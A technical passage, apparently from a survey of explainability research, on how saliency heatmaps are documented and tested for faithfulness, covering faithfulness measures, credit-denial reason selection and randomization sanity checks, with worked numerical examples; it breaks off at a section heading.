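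In medical imaging, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a scorecard. All of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The first part of the scorecard describes the method, its limitations, its intended readers, their task and the model. The second part reports four criteria:

- *consistency*, or stability under small changes to the image
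- *plausibility*, which they measure as overlap with the true location of the lesion
- *fidelity*, their term for faithfulness
- *usefulness*, which requires a study with medical professionals

They tried the first three criteria on Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM, two methods related to Grad-CAM. The test set had 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion at an exactly known location. Ablation-CAM scored higher on both plausibility and fidelity. The heatmaps changed noticeably with the radiation dose and the rotation of the image, although the lesion detector's accuracy remained stable. These results come from a single detector, trained on images of fatty breasts with larger lesions than those in the test.

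Lago and colleagues want methods to pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before medical experts spend time on them. They set no pass marks, because these should depend on the application. However, requiring plausibility could filter out useful heatmaps. Their paper describes a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image. A faithful heatmap would reveal this flaw by highlighting the background, but it would get a low plausibility score, so the experts might never see it. It would be safer to treat low plausibility as a reason to investigate the model.

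*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) covers explanation methods of all kinds, with 36 entries in five groups. Some entries concern risks that saliency cards omit, such as whether explanations leak training data or help someone copy the model. Sokol and Flach also suggest marking whether an entry describes the algorithm or a particular piece of software, because an implementation can lose the method's theoretical guarantees.

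Their fact sheet for LIME, for example, records a problem with tabular data. LIME is supposed to explain a model's behaviour near one input, but its standard software sorts tabular values into bins and then samples from them, so the samples resemble the whole dataset more than the input's neighbourhood. LIME usually compensates by giving more weight to samples closer to the input. The sheet also records that nobody had studied whether LIME's explanations are consistent, such as whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Authors fill in these sheets themselves, and when they admit a gap like this one, readers can see which test is missing.

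### A card for Integrated Gradients on chest X-rays

Suppose a hospital uses Integrated Gradients to explain a network that detects pneumothorax and other conditions on chest X-rays. It uses the average of 500 healthy X-rays as the baseline because a black baseline could hide a pneumothorax. The hospital then replaces the network with a newer one.

| Entry | On the card for the old network | With the new network |
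|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Same heatmap every time, because the baseline is fixed | Still holds |
| Hyperparameter dependence | Depends on the baseline and the number of steps | Still holds, but the chosen values need checking |
| Model agnosticism | Needs a differentiable network and access to its gradients | Still holds, if the new network allows this access |
| Computational efficiency | Time per X-ray | Needs new timing |
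| Semantic directness | Pixel's difference from the baseline, times the average gradient along the path | Still holds |
| Input sensitivity | Proof of completeness; deletion test result | Proof holds; needs a new test |
| Label sensitivity | Comparison of heatmaps for different conditions | Needs a new test |
| Model sensitivity | Proof of implementation invariance; randomization test result | Proof holds; needs a new test |
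| Minimality | Ratio of the highest attribution to the average | Needs a new measurement |
| Perceptual correspondence | Match between brightness and attribution; overlap with radiologists' outlines | Needs a new test |

The settings need checking because a number of steps that is enough for one network may be too few for another. Suppose the old network's pneumothorax logit is 4.0 for an X-ray and 0.5 for the baseline, so the attributions should add up to 3.5. With 50 steps they add up to 3.48, which is close enough. If the new network gives the same two logits but its score changes more abruptly along the path, 50 steps might give a total of only 3.1. That is 11% too low, so the new network would need more steps.

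The baseline could also become unsuitable. An average of 500 X-rays is blurrier than any real one, and the new network might classify it as diseased because of the blur. The heatmap would then compare the patient's X-ray with one classified as diseased.

Boggust and colleagues timed Integrated Gradients at around a tenth of a second for a 224 × 224 pixel image. A 1,024 × 1,024 X-ray has about 21 times as many pixels. The computation in a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so the same calculation could take about two seconds.

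The proofs still hold because they depend only on the formula, but they can't replace the tests. Completeness does not guarantee that the network needs the brightest pixels, so the hospital has to repeat the deletion test to check whether it does. Implementation invariance applies only to networks with identical outputs, so it doesn't show how the new network's heatmaps depend on what that network has learned.

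A change in the overlap with radiologists' outlines could mean that the new heatmaps are less faithful. It could also mean that they are faithful and the new network has learned to recognise the chest tubes that doctors use to treat a pneumothorax. The overlap score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why results for one model may not apply to another

A saliency card describes a method, but faithfulness depends on the method, the model and the data together. For example, let a and b be two signs of disease, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let occlusion remove one sign at a time by setting it to 0.

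Suppose one network computes a + b. The output is 2 when both signs are present and 1 when either is removed, so each sign gets an attribution of 1. Now suppose we use the same method, settings and input on a second network, which computes max(a, b), the larger of the two values. The output is 1 when both signs are present and stays at 1 when either is removed, so both attributions are 0 and the heatmap is blank. It would be wrong to conclude that the network ignored both signs, because removing both would lower the output to 0.

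The result also depends on the data. If a patient has only sign a, removing it lowers the second network's output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives a score of 1 to sign a and 0 to sign b. This correctly shows what the network used. Occlusion could therefore pass a test in which most patients have only one sign, but produce blank heatmaps at a hospital where most patients have both.

A test can also be less informative for one model than for another. The biologist in the interviews pointed out that a common test of model sensitivity replaces a layer's weights with random numbers. If the layer is redundant, the network may behave much as before, and a method could fail the test for correctly leaving its heatmap unchanged.

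Published results are still useful for narrowing the choice of methods. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomised, which is a good reason to distrust the method on a similar network. Passing a test on photographs is weaker evidence that a method will pass on X-rays, because the new network may have redundant features or other behaviour that was absent from the original test. Interview participants wanted results for their own models and data, and suggested software that would run the tests and generate a customised card.

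Documentation for individual models could include such results, but it often doesn't cover explanations. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) examined model cards, which describe a trained model and its intended use, and found no information on explainability in any of them.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with a card for a single explanation of a particular model's decision. In one example, a model rejects a loan application and the explanation suggests increasing savings to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice also works for larger savings, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but changes in other circumstances, such as the applicant's job, could alter the decision.

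The provider has to work out these conditions from the model, because the applicant can't infer them from the advice alone. A model that behaves erratically on similar inputs could give the same advice. Günther and colleagues designed their cards for tabular data, where conditions such as "savings above 100 Deutschmarks" are easy to state. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it is much harder to describe in a few sentences which changes would leave a heatmap valid.

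## What does it mean for a heatmap to be faithful?

The general definition of faithfulness, that a heatmap "accurately represents the model's behaviour", is not enough to measure it because it doesn't specify which behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition in the research on language models. Papers tended to introduce their own tests, which rested on different assumptions. Some assumed that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, an assumption close to the axiom of implementation invariance. Tests that remove parts of the input assumed that each part contributes independently of the others, which is often false.

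The same highlight can also support several claims. Someone might take a bright region to mean that the score would fall without it, or that the region alone would be enough to produce the score. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" for this reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a text classifier with two parts. A selector picks out some words, and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had treated the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives no other input. But the selector could encode its own decision in the positions of the words, whatever the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict the model's decision from the positions alone. For one model of film reviews, this network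 was right 69% of the time, where chance was 50%. They note that the predictor could be using the positions, though the result doesn't prove that it does.

### Three formulas

Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class for image x. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures for a set R of highlighted words, and both also work for regions of an image:

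comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when R is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when everything except R is removed, so lower is better.

To apply these formulas to a heatmap, a tester has to decide how many of the highest-scoring pixels belong to R. For text, DeYoung and colleagues set this number to the average number of words that people had highlighted in each dataset. They also averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They describe the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

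Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, uses the attributions themselves:

infidelity = average over I of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions, and I is a list of changes to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses. The altered image is x − I, so the square bracket contains the actual fall in the score. The product φ · I multiplies each attribution by the change in its pixel and sums the results, which gives the fall predicted from the attributions. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, and 0 is a perfect result.

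The formula requires attributions per unit of change. In the earlier model 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 6, setting b to 0 lowers the output by 6. The gradient (3, 1) correctly predicts a fall of 1 × 6 = 6. Gradient times input gives (3, 6), which predicts a fall of 6 × 6 = 36, even though 6 is the correct contribution of b. The tester first has to divide each of these contributions by the feature's distance from the baseline, which turns (3, 6) back into (3, 1). Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of attribution separately.

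The distribution of I also affects which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time. Occlusion is optimal when features are set to zero one at a time, and the Shapley value is optimal when random subsets are set to zero with a particular weighting. Finding that occlusion has low infidelity when features are removed one at a time therefore confirms little more than that occlusion follows its definition.

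### One model, two winners

Suppose a pneumonia classifier responds to a cloudy patch in the left lung (a), a cloudy patch in the right lung (b) and a hospital's marker (c):

score = 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.4 × c

All three features have the value 1, so the score is 1. Removing a feature sets it to 0. One heatmap highlights only the left patch, and another highlights only the marker.

| Highlighted | Score with this alone | Sufficiency loss | Score without it | Comprehensiveness |
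|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, left patch | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {c}, marker | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The left patch is the better explanation by sufficiency, and the marker is the better one by comprehensiveness. The two measures disagree because the left patch is redundant. It can produce 0.6 alone, but removing it changes nothing because the right patch has the same effect. The marker produces less alone, but removing it lowers the output because nothing else can replace it.

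The conflict remains when the heatmap highlights two features. The left patch and the marker together produce the full score, so their sufficiency loss is 0, compared with 0.4 for the two patches. But removing the two patches lowers the score by 0.6, while removing the left patch and the marker lowers it by only 0.4. So sufficiency is best when the heatmap shows one of the redundant patches with the marker, and comprehensiveness is best when it shows both patches.

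The infidelity ranking of two heatmaps can reverse depending on whether features are removed singly or together. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 0, 0 and 0.4. The attributions (0, 0, 0.4) match these drops exactly, so their infidelity is 0, while the Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) have an infidelity of 0.06. Removing all three at once lowers the score by 1. The Shapley values sum to 1, so their infidelity is now 0, while (0, 0, 0.4) has an infidelity of 0.36.

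Such reversals can occur even when adding a feature never lowers the model's score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a four-feature model with this property and compares three explanations of one output. A different explanation scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Reversals also occur with trained models. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, gradients beat attention weights on comprehensiveness but lost to them on sufficiency in five of seven datasets, often by small margins.

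### The faithfulness functional

Shanklin and colleagues write many of these measures in a single form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness of e = A[ℓ(x, x′)], with x′ drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, and the other symbols stand for three choices:

- *Comparisons* (ν) are the altered inputs x′ that the tester compares with the original x, and how often each one occurs.
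- The *assessment rule* (ℓ) turns the scores s(x) and s(x′) into a judgement of how well the model's response fits the explanation.
- *Aggregation* (A) combines the judgements into one number, usually by taking the mean.

To rebuild infidelity, draw a change I and let x′ = x − I, so that x − x′ = I. The assessment for each comparison is

ℓ = −(s(x) − s(x′) − φ · (x − x′))²

and the aggregation is the mean. The result is infidelity with a minus sign, which makes larger values better. It therefore ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original formula does.

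Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight measures in this way, including the four below and a version of the insertion curve.

| Measure | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input changed by a random I | Minus the squared error of the predicted fall | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | Input without R | Fall in score | Mean of one value |
| Sufficiency | R alone | Minus the fall in score | Mean of one value |
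| Faithfulness correlation | Input without a random set of features | Actual fall, paired with the sum of the removed features' attributions | Correlation |

Aggregation is easy to overlook, but it can change whether a heatmap is judged faithful. In the pneumonia example with features removed one at a time, doubling the attributions from (0, 0, 0.4) to (0, 0, 0.8) leaves the correlation at 1. Infidelity rises from 0 to about 0.05, because the predicted fall for the marker is twice the actual one. Correlation is enough if someone needs only the relative sizes of the attributions, but not if they want to predict how far the score will fall.

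The functional covers only tests that keep the model fixed and change its input. Tests that retrain the model or randomize its weights need a different form.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation between an explanation and a model. An explanation's accuracy can be judged only against a definite claim, and a heatmap alone doesn't specify one. On this view, sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure different quantities, so better measurement will not make them agree.

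This argument is convincing for the pneumonia example, where every number is exact and the two measures still disagree. It is weaker as an argument that researchers share one concept of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues find that all eight measures judge an explanation by the model's scores on altered inputs, but the functional covers only measures that do so. This selection leaves out the rival concept that a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to measures within their scope.

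### Reasons for refusing credit

If the general definition leaves choices open, something else has to justify them. Shanklin and colleagues look for that justification in the explanation's purpose and the rules that govern it, using credit denial notices as their case. A US lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

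Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons a notice gives when a machine-learning model makes the decision. Their procedure groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in risk score among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure ranks notices exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would, so it includes a faithfulness test, though its designers never stated one.

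One open choice is which reference profile to compare an applicant with. Suppose each late payment adds 1 to the risk score, and each percentage point of the credit limit in use adds 0.08. An applicant has 3 late payments and uses 60% of the limit. Relative to a barely approved profile of 1 late payment and 50% use, late payments contribute 2 and credit use 0.8. Relative to an excellent profile of no late payments and 10% use, late payments contribute 3 and credit use 4. The main reason for refusal changes from late payments to credit use, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

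Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused the application, and it should show applicants where they fell short. One method in the official guidance also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a reference, but its published example uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of each feature.

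Deciding how to treat factors that act together is harder. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value divides the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

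Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but overlook redundant factors. If two bad factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, changing just one would leave the penalty in place, so both would be ranked as having no effect on it. Shanklin and colleagues don't settle which ranking rule to use. The context therefore justified one part of the test but not this one, and a lender could choose whichever rule suits it.

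### Could one causal definition settle the matter?

A single definition would remove that freedom. Causality is the obvious candidate, because people usually want an explanation to identify what made the model produce its output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes a causal theory as the foundation for faithful interpretation. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every part of a neural network exactly, which is impossible with the weather or an economy. They also object that LIME checks only whether a simple model matches a network's outputs near the input, which reveals nothing about the steps inside the network.

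*Walk the Talk?* (2025), for example, uses a single causal definition for language models that explain their own answers. It defines faithfulness as the correlation between each concept's actual effect on the answer to a question containing it and the effect that the explanation implies.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) applies a formal theory of causes in individual cases to image classifiers. It defines a sufficient explanation as a minimal set of pixels that gives the original class when all other pixels are masked, and a necessary explanation as a minimal set whose masking changes the class. Both definitions are exact, but they can select different pixels in the same image. If the pneumonia classifier reports the disease at a score of 0.5 or more, either patch alone is a sufficient explanation, while the necessary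 explanation contains both patches.

The marker is in neither explanation, although it adds 0.4 to the score. If the threshold were 0.7, every sufficient set would contain the marker, and the marker alone would be a necessary set. An auditor looking for shortcuts could therefore miss the marker by explaining the class instead of the score. Kelly and Chockler extend their definitions to include the model's confidence, which would help here, but the auditor must then choose a confidence level.

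The result can also depend on which other pixels are visible. In one of Kelly and Chockler's photographs, a network recognised a ladybug from a small set of pixels with the rest masked. When they revealed a few more pixels, the network's answer changed to a young newt, although it classified the whole photograph as a ladybug. They therefore distinguish explanations that work against one masked background from those that work against several. They also let the user choose what replaces the masked pixels.

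Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues accept a similar limit. They write that the correct measure of faithfulness "will depend on the situation", and leave the user to decide how to judge similarity, which interventions to test and how to summarize the results. These choices closely match the assessment rule, the comparisons and the aggregation in the faithfulness functional. A causal definition excludes some evidence, such as whether a heatmap looks right to a radiologist, because it requires testers to intervene on the model or its input. However, testers still have to choose the interventions.

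Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, prove that one explanation can be optimal on ten faithfulness measures at once, and they train a network to approximate it. The proof assumes that there is an explanation whose attributions best match the falls in score for every collection of removed sets. The pneumonia example has no such explanation, because two comparisons require opposite rankings of the marker and the right patch. Removing the marker alone lowers the score more than removing the right patch alone, so the marker needs the higher attribution. But removing both patches lowers the score more than removing the left patch and the marker, so the right patch needs the higher attribution. The network may still do well on average, and it had the best overall results in their experiments, but the theorem doesn't remove conflicts that come from redundancy.

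### The test needs its own specification

A faithfulness score has no definite meaning until the tester specifies the test as fully as the heatmap, starting with the claim being tested. A developer who suspects a shortcut wants to know whether the pneumonia score depends on the marker, so comprehensiveness is the more suitable measure. A radiologist might instead ask whether the highlighted patch alone would be enough for the diagnosis, which calls for sufficiency. On the same X-ray, the heatmap that highlights the marker scores better on the developer's test, while the one that highlights the left patch scores better on the radiologist's.

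The specification must also include the score under test, the number of pixels to remove, their replacement value, the assessment rule and the aggregation. It also needs a reference score. In DeYoung and colleagues' experiments, randomly chosen words had a comprehensiveness of 0.081 on one dataset, while the best method on another dataset reached only 0.028. The 0.028 was still the better result because random words scored 0.000 on that second dataset.

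Testers should settle all this before they see the results, so that they can't pick the most flattering measure afterwards.

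## Does the heatmap depend on what the model learned?

Before measuring how well a heatmap describes a network, an auditor can check whether the heatmap changes when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues designed two randomization tests for this, which they call sanity checks. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains a new network on shuffled labels.

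### Replacing the weights

The weight test has four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers, and compute the heatmap of the same image again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, compute another heatmap, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

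This version is called cascading randomization. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time and left the rest trained, to find out which layers a heatmap depends on.

For a linear model such as f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the heatmap. In a deep network it may not, because some saliency methods alter the gradient as it passes back to the pixels or multiply it by something that doesn't depend on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by randomizing the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

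### Shuffling the labels

The label test keeps the training images but shuffles their labels, so a picture of a 3 may be labeled 8. A large network can memorize these shuffled labels. The networks Adebayo and colleagues trained this way reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. They compared these networks' heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

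Both networks have trained weights, but only the one trained on correct labels has learned a relationship between images and labels that holds for new images. Suppose a hospital trained a second network on the same CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and got the same heatmaps as from the first. Those heatmaps could not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

### Measuring how much a heatmap changed

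Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity:

- *Unsigned rank correlation* ranks the pixels by the absolute value of their attributions and compares the two rankings.
- *Signed rank correlation* does the same but keeps the plus and minus signs, so a strongly negative pixel ranks last instead of near the top.
- *SSIM*, the structural similarity index, compares the two heatmaps window by window, using the average, the spread and the pattern of the values in each window.
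- *HOG*, short for histogram of oriented gradients, summarizes the directions of the edges in each block of a heatmap. The measure is the correlation between the two summaries.

On all four measures, 1 means two heatmaps are identical and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. As a check, real heatmaps of 50 photographs were compared with random noise, and every average was within 0.005 of zero.

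| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more disconnected patches |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |

Guided Backpropagation failed almost completely on a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized all of the network's weights, the heatmaps from before and after were virtually indistinguishable.

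They concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while Guided Backpropagation fails. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation one, also fails. But the verdict on Grad-CAM depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed about as high as Guided Backpropagation's, so a tester using only SSIM would have failed both.

### Why Integrated Gradients gets two verdicts

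After the top layers of Inception v3 were randomized, the signed rank correlation between the original and new Integrated Gradients heatmaps fell to about zero. The unsigned correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several more stages of randomization.

The cause is the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the difference between the pixel and its baseline, which doesn't depend on the weights. Take an image with four black pixels (value 0) and four white ones (value 1), a black baseline, and these average gradients at the white pixels:

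| Network | Attributions of the black pixels | Attributions of the white pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, −1, −2 |
| Random | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −2, 2, −1 |

The signed rank correlation between the two rows is exactly 0. If we drop the signs, it rises to 0.78, because both heatmaps are dark on the black pixels and bright on the white ones. The white shape is visible whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients, and the shapes in the images still dominated the result.

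Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected that the method passes the randomization test if the tester keeps the signs of the attributions. They are right about the signed values, but a radiologist whose software displays absolute values sees an outline that survives randomization, so the method fails for that display. The test result therefore applies to the whole specification, including how the heatmap is drawn.

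Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the factor's effect by leaving it out. On an Inception network, this roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized heatmaps. They recommend that users compare their heatmaps with and without the factor.

They also ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients changed completely after randomization, with or without the factor. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of those numbers. Positive and negative values largely cancel in the sum, so no fixed shape remains in the heatmap. The averages come from only ten examples for each model, but the reason for the difference is clear, so a method's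 result on photographs may not carry over to text.

### Could a random network rely on the same pixels?

A heatmap might also stay the same because the trained and random networks respond to the same part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network can hardly respond to anything else, so a reasonable heatmap would highlight the digit for both networks. ImageNet photographs often have a similar layout, with one object in the centre.

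In statistical terms, the task is a confounder. It determines what the trained network learns and also which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore want the comparison averaged over several tasks:

effect(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the heatmap of image x for a network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that x comes from task t.

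They added a task in which half of the digits have lost their bottom half and the network must identify which ones. If this task and ordinary digit recognition are equally common, an intact digit comes from digit recognition with probability ⅔ and from the new task with probability ⅓. Guided Backpropagation heatmaps barely differ between the trained and random networks on digit recognition, but they differ obviously on the new task, so the average effect across the two tasks isn't zero.

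Another experiment used pairs of small photographs joined side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the object from one group of classes, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random one.

These results show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged them from example heatmaps, without any of the four similarity measures, and chose tasks that make the difference as large as possible. Guided Backpropagation may still be useless for an ordinary X-ray with one centred object. Their design is most useful as a better test. An auditor could join a chest X-ray to an X-ray of a hand, train the network to diagnose the chest, and check whether the hand goes dark in the heatmap.

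### Noise gets the best score

Some researchers have ranked saliency methods by how much their heatmaps change in the randomization test, assuming that a bigger change is better. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that this ranking conflicts with the results of blurring the most highlighted regions of an image. In the blurring test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the regions that mattered to the score much better than the gradient or Integrated Gradients did, but they ranked below both in the randomization test.

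Part of the explanation lies in the formula for SSIM. For one window of two heatmaps A and B, it is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the averages of the attributions in the window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and σ_AB is their covariance, which is high when the two heatmaps are bright in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose the averages are equal, both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01. SSIM is then about 0.5 if the covariance is 0.5, and about 0.005 if the covariance is 0.

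Binder and colleagues proved that, if the averages are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Independent random noise has zero covariance, so a program that printed random dots without using the image or the network would get a nearly perfect score.

This matters for real methods because the gradient of a deep ReLU network varies so abruptly from pixel to pixel that it resembles noise. A low similarity score for the gradient reflects both a real response to the weights and this noise, and the score alone can't separate them. Several of the critics helped invent LRP, which does badly on the randomization test, but the proof doesn't depend on which method they prefer.

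### What survives when the top layers are random

Cascading randomization starts at the top layer, so the lower layers are still trained for most of the test. Binder and colleagues write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the upper layers being randomized. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, so a faithful heatmap must give that pixel no relevance before or after g is randomized. In one of their photographs, LRP gave little relevance to the surface of a lake, both with the trained network and with everything above layer 12 randomized.

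Regions that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit receives the inputs 5 and 1 and multiplies each by a random weight from the same bell curve centred on zero. When the larger input contributes a positive amount, the smaller one contributes at least as much only about 6% of the time. The output therefore still depends mostly on the same regions, even though it may be meaningless.

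Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, and its 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The heatmap barely changed, which is what a faithful method should produce when the model has changed so little. A method that produced a completely different heatmap would have been less faithful but scored better on the test.

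*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the order of randomization matters. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to the level of guessing as soon as one layer was randomized, whether randomization started at the top or the bottom. But the heatmaps changed faster when it started at the bottom. Even the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization, changed noticeably.

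This explains much of the similarity in the middle of a cascade. It is a weaker defence at the end, when all the weights are random, as they were for the bone X-ray heatmaps. The best remaining defence of Guided Backpropagation in that case is Yona and Greenfeld's suggestion that the trained and random networks might both respond to the outlines of the bones.

### Two repaired versions

Hedström and colleagues propose two new versions of the weight test. They call the original the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, or MPRT.

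*Smooth MPRT* reduces noise in the heatmaps before comparing them. The tester adds slight noise to 50 copies of the image and averages their heatmaps, for both the trained and the randomized network. Averaging removes most of the speckle, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from the weights. The tester randomizes the layers from the bottom up.

With this change, the gradient and SmoothGrad did worse than before, while Guided Backpropagation was barely affected, which fits the theory about noise. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise seems to account for only a small part of the differences between methods.

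*Efficient MPRT* avoids comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel. The tester sorts the attributions of a heatmap into 100 bins by value and calculates the entropy, which is low when most values fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of attributions in bin i. The score is the relative rise in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

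If the values fall evenly into two bins before and four bins after, the entropy doubles from log 2 to log 4, and the score is 1. Pure noise already has high entropy, so its entropy can rise only a little. As intended, random attributions ranked lower than under the original test, but Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below them in some settings.

Efficient MPRT can't detect a change in location alone, because its bins record how often each value occurs but not where. If randomization moved the bright area from the left lung to the right without changing its values, the entropy would stay the same and the score would be 0, even though location matters most to a radiologist.

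The two versions also rank methods differently from the original. Under Efficient MPRT, Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method was best on every network and dataset. Hedström and colleagues scored the reliability of the tests by checking whether results stayed the same under minor disturbances and changed under major ones. In each of 16 comparisons, one of the new versions scored higher than the original, often narrowly. But all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 would be perfect, so these tests are not precise enough to rank saliency methods.

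### High similarity between opposite rankings

Replacing SSIM with another common measure can create the opposite problem. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) randomized all the weights of a small vision transformer for medical images and compared the heatmaps from before and after. One measure was cosine similarity, which multiplies the two heatmaps pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides the total by the heatmaps' overall magnitudes. Another was the overlap between the top 10% of patches in each heatmap, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

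| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

For RISE and gradient-weighted attention rollout, the order of the patches changes almost entirely, even though the heatmaps seem completely unaffected when compared by cosine similarity. This happens when all the attributions are positive and nearly equal. For example, the heatmaps (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) rank three patches in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.9999. Normalizing the heatmaps for display would turn these small differences into bright and dark regions, so the ranking is closer than cosine similarity to what a viewer sees.

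Two runs of RISE on the same trained network can disagree unless they use the same random masks. In a larger comparison in the same study, RISE's patch rankings had a correlation of only 0.011 with those from occlusion, compared with 0.001 for random attributions. Some of the change in rankings after randomization may therefore be sampling noise. A control that reruns RISE on the trained network with new masks would show how much. The randomization results also come from only 28 images, which are enough to show the problem with cosine similarity but too few to rank the methods.

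### Random networks as a statistical comparison

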